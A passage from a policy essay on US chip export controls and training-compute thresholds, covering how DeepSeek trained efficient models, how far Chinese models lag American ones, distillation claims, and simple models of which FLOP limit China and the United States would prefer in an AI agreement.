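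The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Until about 2028, the evidence favours the supporters. The controls may well have made Beijing try harder, but they also withhold the memory and machines it needs to succeed, and Nvidia is pulling further ahead. After that, the critics have a better case. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch, China expands its HBM production eighteenfold by 2030 and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. This would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, so the relative gap would stay wide. But a compute threshold is an absolute number, and with that many chips a Chinese developer could easily train above 10^27 FLOP.

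## How did DeepSeek train strong models with so little compute?

A developer that is short of chips can try to get more capability out of each operation. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this and published its methods. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that matched the leading American models of the time on many tests. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Many people concluded that export controls on chips had failed.

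### What DeepSeek-V3 took to train

DeepSeek states in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula then gives:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also published the chip time, which can be used to check the compute estimate. Pretraining, the main stage, took 2.664 million hours of H800 time, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Each chip must then have averaged 343 trillion operations a second, 35% of its 16-bit peak, which is an ordinary rate for a large run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), gives the cluster's measured speed as 273 billion tokens a day, which also works out to 54 days. The paper counts 250 billion operations per token rather than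 the formula's 222 billion, because it includes the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, and this brings the total for the run to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

All these figures come from DeepSeek, so the agreement between them shows only that its account is consistent. Outsiders can check the model's size, because the weights are public, but they can't verify the number of tokens.

The widely cited training cost of $5.6 million assumes 2.788 million chip-hours, including two short later stages of training, rented at $2 an hour. DeepSeek said at the time that this figure excluded earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei could not confirm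 the reports. If they were correct, DeepSeek's hardware cost about 180 times the $5.6 million figure.

The natural comparison was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with public weights in July 2024. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, ten to twelve times as much as V3 took. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama needed more compute because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, which takes 2,448 billion operations.

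V3 still beat Llama and the other open models in DeepSeek's tests. It scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek rated it as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though weaker on English facts and slightly weaker at software engineering. These scores are now history. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, gets 91% on GPQA, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government.)

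### How the techniques work

Most of the saving in operations comes from a design called a mixture of experts. A language model is a stack of layers, and in an ordinary model every token passes through one large network in each layer. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced that network with 257 small ones, called experts. One of them processes every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, picks the eight highest-scoring experts, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The remaining 248 experts add to what the model can store but perform no operations on that token.

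A router tends to send too much work to a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them while other chips wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus. The router adds this bonus to each expert's score when it picks the top eight, but weights their outputs by the original scores alone. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. This evens out the work with little effect on what the model learns.

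DeepSeek also reduced the memory needed for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. A model keeps a record of every earlier token, called the key-value cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. V3 stores a short summary of each token and reconstructs the full record from it. Its cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, or about 9 gigabytes instead of 66 for a text of 128,000 tokens. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, but it also helps in training reasoning models such as R1, which generate huge numbers of long answers during training.

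DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range of values, so a single very large number can ruin the precision of everything scaled along with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small groups, using groups of 128 for values passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for its parameters. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, so DeepSeek's software moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions. DeepSeek did the most sensitive calculations in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

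Communication between chips was the remaining bottleneck. The experts are spread across many chips, so in every layer each token has to be sent to its experts and back. Without a better schedule, V3's chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one batch of text with the backward pass of another. The chip calculates for one batch while the other's data is in transit, so the exchange adds almost no time.

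Of these techniques, only the mixture of experts greatly reduces the number of operations in training. The 8-bit arithmetic and the scheduling let a developer perform the same operations in fewer chip-hours. Both kinds of saving help a company that cannot buy enough chips, but only reducing the number of operations would help it stay under a limit set in FLOP.

### Which techniques were responses to the controls

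To make the H800 comply with the 2022 rules, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek worked around this. Its engineers gave each eight-chip server eight network cards, and during training they avoided splitting single calculations across several chips, because that needs the fastest links. They also changed the model so that the router sends each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the slower network between servers once for each server, and the chips inside pass it on over their faster links. Zhao and colleagues include DualPipe among these adaptations, although it would also save time on unrestricted chips.

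The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which Google was already using in big models before the controls began in 2022. The H100 also has 8-bit arithmetic, with the same weakness in its additions, and a compressed cache is useful on any chip. Amodei therefore seems right, for most of the methods, that the controls "were not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations.

It's less clear that Amodei was right to say DeepSeek had nearly as many resources as American companies. DeepSeek designed its network for up to 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" it installed just over two thousand. A full network could have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 54 days, which is most of Llama's total. Installing so few chips is hard to reconcile with a stock of 50,000, unless most of them were in other clusters or used for other work. The controls probably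 limited the size of V3's training run more than they inspired its design.

### Chinese models in 2026

DeepSeek's training runs have grown only slowly since then. The company describes two successors in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the formula gives their pretraining compute. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced in July, is bigger. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists its size from the published configuration, but its compute also depends on how much text Moonshot trained it on.

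| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (US, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | Unknown | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP if 33 trillion tokens |

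V4-Flash took less pretraining compute than V3, yet after pretraining alone it beats V3.2, an updated V3, on most of DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek followed in September with a new small model that, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), matches V4-Pro at the same stage while using far fewer parameters per token, partly because of better training data. The table excludes later training stages, which used very little compute for V3 but may now add a good deal.

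All these runs are much smaller than China's hardware would allow. The 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the Kimi K3 row is about a twentieth of what Alibaba's Zhangbei site could perform in a hundred days. One reason is that the final run is a small part of a developer's work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Less information is available about the newest Qwen models because their developer, Alibaba, has been moving towards closed releases.

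Chinese chips have played a larger part in running DeepSeek's models than in training them. DeepSeek uses Huawei's Ascend chips to serve V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. That month, a Huawei-led team announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, meaning it had refined the model after pretraining. The team used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. DeepSeek now plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. An earlier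 attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips failed, so V5 will be a serious test of whether DeepSeek can do without Nvidia.

### How many months behind?

In its V4 paper, DeepSeek puts its best model three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests. CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months. CAISI's estimate is probably better because it covers more kinds of tasks and includes non-public tests that developers could not have trained on. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu (now called Z.ai), was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

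Some other comparisons show only a small gap. The top American model leads the top Chinese one by 2.7%, according to the Stanford figures in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from October, puts the difference at around 3%. But a small difference in scores can hide a large one in ability when the tests have become too easy. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scores 98.6% and the best American model scores 100%. On a private programming test, GLM-5.2 scores 42%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

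Kimi K3 shows the same unevenness. It beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It did much worse when the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) tested its hacking skills. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 software vulnerabilities, while those models did so on about half.

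Averages over several years are more informative than a single release. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by four months in 2026. Amodei had said V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. So the gap has not changed much in two years.

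### How much comes from American models?

Distillation is a rival explanation for these results. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers instead of finding better methods, and so benefit from compute that someone else paid for. This could explain some of V3's quality, but not its low FLOP count, which follows from the model's size and the amount of training text. DeepSeek acknowledges that it distilled reasoning skills into V3 from one of its own R1 models. Amodei declined to take a position on reports that DeepSeek had also distilled Western models.

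More specific accusations have followed. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Both accusers have an interest in the conclusion, and outsiders cannot fully judge the committee's report because part of its material is in a classified annex.

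Distilling a model takes little data. According to Epoch AI, about four billion tokens are enough to pass on much of R1's ability, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. When DeepSeek trained small Qwen models on R1's answers, a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%. On GPQA, however, it scored 34%, against R1's 72%. A small model can apparently learn a narrow skill this way much more easily than broad knowledge. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation makes training several times more efficient across a wide range of tasks, but probably not ten times.

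The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's uneven results could be a sign of distillation. American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so a competitor would find few such answers to copy. But Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on hacking tasks, and the test results alone don't show which explanation is right.

Distillation probably explains part of DeepSeek's progress, but it cannot explain the engineering in V3, which DeepSeek published in enough detail for others to use. Developers also cannot use distillation to surpass the model they are copying, and American companies can restrict access to their best models.

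### Does efficiency make the controls futile?

One reading of DeepSeek's success is that chip controls no longer matter, because Chinese developers can make up for missing chips with better methods. Amodei argued instead that V3 was roughly what the usual fall in costs would predict. Training a model of a given quality was becoming about four times cheaper each year, and V3 was about a year newer than its American rivals and somewhat weaker, so a cost about eight times lower was normal. He expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods too, and to put the savings into training better models rather than use fewer chips.

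A rough calculation helps test the two readings. The largest AI sites have been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest American training runs grow at the same rate, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, effective compute at the frontier grows about tenfold a year. A developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would then be a year behind. Epoch AI considers a tenfold gap typical for Chinese developers. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Chinese developers lag by only seven months on average, which corresponds to about a fourfold gap. On these assumptions, they have made up the remaining factor of two or three through better methods, distillation or both.

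DeepSeek's efficiency is a real achievement, but it does not make the controls futile. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, as Epoch AI notes, even though DeepSeek published its main methods two years ago. Epoch's explanation, which is close to Amodei's, is that good ideas spread in both directions, so they help the developers with more chips at least as much. More chips also let developers run more experiments, which is how they find new ideas.

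Amodei's larger forecast has been less accurate so far. He expected that if China could not get "millions of chips", well-enforced controls could leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. ChinaTalk estimates that China already has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including those it rents abroad, though they are spread over many companies. The controls have so far kept Chinese models some months behind, but not out of the competition.

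The lag could now grow, because the November rule threatens Chinese developers' access to the chips they rent abroad, and American companies are trying to stop distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cites both the export controls and the crackdown on distillation as reasons why Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. A nine-month lag would still be well within the range of the past three years.

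## Would China gain most from a low threshold, a high one or none?

A training threshold could limit the size of the models that Chinese developers may train, but it could also shrink the lead that American developers get from having more chips. A simple model illustrates this tradeoff for China. Each country has a ceiling, the largest training run its chips allow, and a threshold T cuts any larger run down to T. The model ignores differences in data, methods and later training, and it assumes that both countries train right up to their ceilings.

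The ceilings here are round numbers, 10^26 FLOP for China and 10^27 for the United States. The Chinese figure is cautious, because Huawei's data centre at Horinger could already perform slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days.

### Four cases

| Threshold | Largest Chinese run | Largest American run | American lead | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, below both ceilings | 10^25 | 10^25 | None | 90% of its largest run |
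| 10^26, at China's ceiling | 10^26 | 10^26 | None | Nothing |
| 3 × 10^26, between the ceilings | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 times | Nothing |
| No threshold | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10 times | Nothing |

With no threshold, the largest American run is ten times the size of the largest Chinese one, a lead of about a year at recent rates of progress. Lowering T from 10^27 to 10^26 shrinks only the American run, so China closes the gap without losing any capability of its own. Below 10^26, both runs shrink equally, and China loses capability without gaining on the United States. As long as China cares at least a little about both its own capability and the American lead, its best threshold in this model is its own ceiling of 10^26.

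Ranking the other options requires an assumption about how much China cares about the American lead and how much about its own capability. Suppose a threshold gains a point for each factor of ten it takes off the American lead and loses a point for each factor of ten it takes off China's largest run. A threshold of 10^26 then scores +1 and one of 3 × 10^26 about +0.5. At 10^25 the gain and loss cancel out, so China would be indifferent between that threshold and none. At 10^24, where MIRI would put its ban, the score is −1. The equal weights are arbitrary. A government that cared twice as much about the American lead as about its own capability would find 10^24 no worse than having no threshold.

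The United States would most prefer having no threshold and least prefer one of 10^24. Any threshold below 10^27 reduces both its capability and its lead, and the combined loss grows as the threshold falls.

### When China's ceiling moves

How much compute China can get depends partly on American policy. Rhodium Group projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. If Washington cracks down on smuggling and remote rental and stops licensing the H200, the ratio reaches 12 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or 5 if it grows fast. If Trump instead steers Chinese customers towards American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5 with slow growth in Chinese production, or 3 with fast growth.

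These figures are national totals. If the largest training runs differ by the same ratios and the American ceiling stays at 10^27 FLOP, a 17-fold gap would put China's ceiling at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and a threefold gap would put it at 3.3 × 10^26. In the first case, a threshold of 10^26 would be high for China because it is above China's ceiling, and American developers could still train runs 1.7 times as large as China's largest. In the second case, the same threshold would be low, and Chinese developers would have to cut their largest run by 70%.

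The compute threshold that suits China falls if the US tightens its chip controls, and rises if the US loosens them or Huawei grows faster. Beijing therefore has a reason to want the threshold and the chip rules settled together.

### How expected catch-up changes the choice

An agreement might last for years, so China also has to consider how large a training run its developers could manage later. At the end of 2028, a Chinese developer might manage a run of about 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP if the controls hold, or about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP if Washington lifts them. Meta's planned site of 3.7 million H100-equivalents could by then perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a hundred days. The scores in the table are for a threshold that is still at 10^26 FLOP.

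| End of 2028 | American lead with no threshold | Gain from closing it | Loss of Chinese compute | Net score for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in force | 20 times | +1.3 | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| Controls lifted | 3.3 times | +0.5 | −1.6 | −1.1 |

A limit of 10^26 benefits China while it is short of chips. Once China has plenty, the same limit hurts it, because the limit then removes a smaller American lead and forbids larger Chinese runs. If Beijing expects the controls to end, or Huawei to overcome them, it should want a higher threshold, a short agreement or a schedule for raising the limit. The chip controls therefore make a threshold more attractive to China, and removing them as part of a deal would make it less attractive. This is an inference from rough estimates, but only large errors in them would reverse the conclusion.

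China can also catch up by learning from the leader. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. If the leader stops, and the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, catching up takes

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

Here G is the capability gap at the moment the leader stops, a is how much of that gap the follower's own research closes each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion closes the gap quickly at first, then slows as there is less left to copy. The follower therefore takes longer to catch up than one would expect from the size of the lead.

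Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped advancing. These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of China. They imply that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion. With as much compute as the leader, the same follower would catch up in 4.4 months.

That speed would be a problem for China as well as for the United States. If both countries pause but keep adding chips, a follower that secretly resumed work could reach the frozen frontier sooner the longer the pause had lasted. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. The United States would have less time to notice and respond, and after about 19 months the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating would outweigh a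 country's gains from the agreement. A follower with the leader's compute needs 2.7 times as much monitoring from the first day, so China would have to accept more inspection if it had more chips.

Gan's results also suggest that the follower is unlikely to win by cheating. In one simulation, the follower secretly overtakes the leader while the leader observes a three-year pause. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, less than four months after restarting. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace.

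### Where the proposed thresholds fall

MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would cut China's largest feasible run by 99% and the United States' by 99.9%. It would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues also list DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, among the models just over the threshold.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP should be close to ideal for China, but it might not block any training runs today. Kimi K3's training run, the largest Chinese one with a rough public estimate, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26. The United States has the chips for much larger runs, but if its developers use them for other work, the threshold does not reduce their lead. Signing now would benefit China by stopping larger American runs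 later.

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would set the limit on training at 10^27 FLOP. If the export controls hold, Chinese developers will not be able to reach that level until about the end of 2028. The limit would not constrain them until then, but it would also leave American developers most of their advantage.

### The case for limiting only the leader

In the model, China's ideal is a threshold that constrains the United States but not China. China could still prefer such a threshold even if it feared a catastrophe, because most of the danger may come from the leading country. In Gan's simulation, the probability of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27% if both do. A follower that believed these figures would expect the leader's pause alone to provide nearly all the safety benefit of a joint pause.

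The figures depend on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone, and on a very high starting risk. They also cover only a short pause. After twelve months the follower overtakes the leader and becomes the country that has to stop. A two-year pause by both countries cuts the probability to 7%, which the leader could not achieve alone without losing its lead.

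An equal limit at China's level has some support among outside observers. alesziegler, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that China would not accept lower AI capabilities than America's, so a deal would require the United States either to stop and wait for China or to reduce its capabilities to China's level. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) similarly argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently second. None of them gives a figure in FLOP. The claim that Beijing would ask for a threshold near its own ceiling is an inference from the arithmetic.

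The model probably overstates how good such a limit would be for China. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by learning from American models, whether through published methods or distillation, slowing American developers would slow them too. Gan's 81% depends on assumptions, but even if the true figure were half that, a threshold at China's ceiling would noticeably slow China's own progress while narrowing its gap with the leader.

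### The case for a low threshold

A low threshold would make America's main advantage useless for training. A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs only a few hundred H100s, and either country can get many times that number. A low threshold would also reduce the risk that someone builds an AI nobody can control, which would threaten China regardless of who built it.

The people who argue for strict limits are mostly American, and they start from this danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so the United States cannot get those years without a deal. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate either MIRI's agreement or the project's own Plan A. Under Plan A, the two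 countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

China might agree to a deal that kept the US from racing ahead. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that would let both countries take their time without worrying about the other racing ahead. The campaign group PauseAI similarly argues that China should want a treaty if it guarantees that other countries will stop too, in a passage quoted in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Both arguments assume that China fears the race more than it hopes to gain from it.

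A better argument, though again an inference, is that China may not need frontier models very much. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted a general-purpose technology that would improve many industries and services, and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten, China could accept models one or two years behind America's if it put them into robots, drones and factories faster. MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use, so China could continue this strategy while America lost the chance to pull further ahead.

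For China, the same provision is also the biggest weakness of a low threshold. American developers would keep the better models they have already trained, and Chinese developers could not legally train better ones to match them. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, because it would otherwise let developers build stronger models below the threshold. DeepSeek made up for missing chips with this kind of research, and Chinese developers could no longer do the same. Both countries would face equal limits on new training, but the gap between their existing models would stay fixed. A threshold this low may therefore give China something close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib say it will not accept.

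At 10^26, by contrast, developers could keep improving their methods unless the agreement restricted research too. Chinese models trained at the limit could eventually match the American models from before the agreement. So even if China cares only about parity, it has a reason to prefer a threshold near its own ceiling to a much lower one.

### The case for no threshold

Chinese commentators have mostly treated American talk of a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. In September, Xijia Qi (2026) collected several such reactions for the state-run Global Times in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said American companies were nervous because Chinese models were improving fast, and that these companies "want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called warnings about runaway AI a cover for companies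 whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

A state newspaper is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what it would accept in private. The experts were also reacting to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who, as Qi points out, had called for a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China at the same time. That combination understandably looked like containment. None of the experts addresses the different case of a limit that would stop American training runs but not Chinese ones.

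Still, China has reasons to refuse any threshold. Even one that China cannot reach would require inspection, because the United States would want proof that China had not reached it. Under MIRI's draft, Chinese companies would need approval to train even fairly small models, and it would come from a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. Inspection would also reveal where China's chips are. Astral Codex Ten notes that the location tags that could help monitor a pause would also make smuggling much easier to stop. ChinaTalk estimates that China has smuggled in the equivalent of about 450,000 H100s, so declaring its chips honestly could be awkward.

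In the scoring above, inspection lowers China's score by the same amount at any threshold. If that amount is more than half a point, a threshold of 3 × 10^26 is worse for China than none, even though it forbids nothing that China can do. According to earlier research that Gan cites, arms control is rare for much the same reason: the openness needed to prove compliance can weaken a country's security. Gan's model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so it probably predicts agreement in some cases where two rivals would not agree.

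Distrust makes this worse. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that American chip controls have blocked progress towards an international safety regime, which cannot work without China. In a forum post, alesziegler argues that successful controls also make an equal deal harder for the United States to accept, because it would have to give up a larger lead. The post suggests that this may be why the United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviets had more or less caught up.

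Finally, China may expect to win later, and a lasting threshold would take away most of the reward for catching up. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Chinese plan is to catch up with American chip production in about ten years and follow closely behind until then. This claim rests mostly on private conversations, so it is weak evidence about the government. But China may be wrong to expect this, since in Rhodium's strict scenario with slow growth in Chinese chipmaking, the gap is wider in 2030 than it is now. A country that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from a limit than one that expects to catch up.

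### How belief in catastrophe changes the ranking

The scores so far leave out the danger from AI itself. The model can account for it by adding a bonus for every factor of ten by which a threshold shrinks the world's largest run. The table gives China's score with bonuses of zero, half a point and two points.

| Threshold | No concern about catastrophe | Some concern (0.5) | Great concern (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
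| 10^24 | −1 | +0.5 | +5 |
| 10^25 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| 10^26 | +1 | +1.5 | +3 |
| 3 × 10^26 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If China is somewhat concerned, it still likes a 10^26 threshold best, but it now prefers even a 10^24 ban to no threshold. It prefers a threshold below its own ceiling only if the bonus is more than one point, which means it values a cut in the world's largest run more than an equal cut in its own. China therefore needs much less concern to accept a low threshold than to prefer one.

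Under the same scoring, the United States would, oddly, accept a threshold of 10^24 more readily than one of 10^26. The 10^26 threshold takes away a point of capability and a point of lead, so the bonus must exceed two points before Washington prefers it to no threshold. For 10^24, the bonus needs to exceed only about 1.3 points. The 10^26 threshold already eliminates America's lead in training, and if Washington is worried enough to give that up, it may as well choose the lower threshold for the added safety. So if the bonus is 1.5 points for Washington and 0.5 for Beijing, both prefer the 10^24 threshold to none, but Washington rejects the 10^26 threshold that China would like best. The frozen gap between existing models would make the lower threshold worse for China, and better for the United States, than these scores suggest.

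Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a related result with a more formal model. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, or to pause and remove the risk. The prize goes to one of them in either case, and a larger capability gap makes it more likely to be the leader. If the leader pauses, the state behind will pause too only if

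cost of catastrophe ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × P − 1

In a winner-takes-all contest where the safety of racing is 0.85 and the uncertainty about who will win is 0.1, two equal states pause if they think a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. A state far behind pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 4.2 times as bad, and that figure rises to about 19 if the leader keeps racing.

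The state that is behind is harder to persuade because a pause preserves the gap. It would probably lose when the contest resumed, while racing gives it a chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call the case in which only the leader wants to pause "Subversion". Their result suggests that chip controls make a pause less attractive to China by pushing it further behind. It also suggests that less fear would be needed to support a threshold that lets China catch up than a pause that freezes the gap. This second point is an inference, since their measure of the gap also includes research progress and GDP.

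A voluntary pause would look hopeless if China were not worried about catastrophe at all. In Gan's illustrative example, the United States needs at least 6.9 months to catch and answer a secret Chinese advance before it becomes decisive, and it has 12 months at the start of a pause. But 60% of each country's gain from cooperating comes from the lower risk of catastrophe. If China puts that risk at zero and the other numbers stay the same, its gain shrinks, cheating becomes more tempting and the time required rises to about 54 months.

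Much therefore depends on what Chinese leaders believe about superintelligence, and the evidence is mixed. According to Astral Codex Ten, they mostly do not believe in it, or they would worry more about letting America have models a year or two ahead of theirs. More recently, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's theory journal warned in November that AI could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. The post also gives the impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

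Those beliefs could change quickly. In the Carnegie Endowment interview *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer attributes Beijing's rejection of a slowdown to its rivalry with Washington and doubts that the rejection is permanent. He thinks China may reconsider if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. But the chip controls may delay that evidence, because they keep Chinese models some months behind the American ones, where such signs would probably appear first.

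## What would a cap on training compute leave uncapped?

Even if a threshold made the largest American and Chinese training runs the same size, most of each country's AI chips would remain free for other work. The run that produces a model accounts for a small part of a leading developer's compute spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts, that costs about $140 million, or about 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

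Anthropic spent most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI estimates in *AI scaling* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Much of the rest is in American data centres, and its owners could rent more of it to AI developers.

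### Ten times the inference compute

Suppose two states hold equally capable models, each with 100 billion active parameters, but one state has ten times as many chips to run them on. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Inference usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does, so this estimate assumes 10% utilisation. At that rate, each H100 can generate about 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each.

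| | State with fewer chips | State with more chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100s for inference | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Copies running at once | 1 million | 10 million |
| Tokens written per day | 4.3 trillion | 43 trillion |
| Time to write 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on | 7.6 days | 18 hours |

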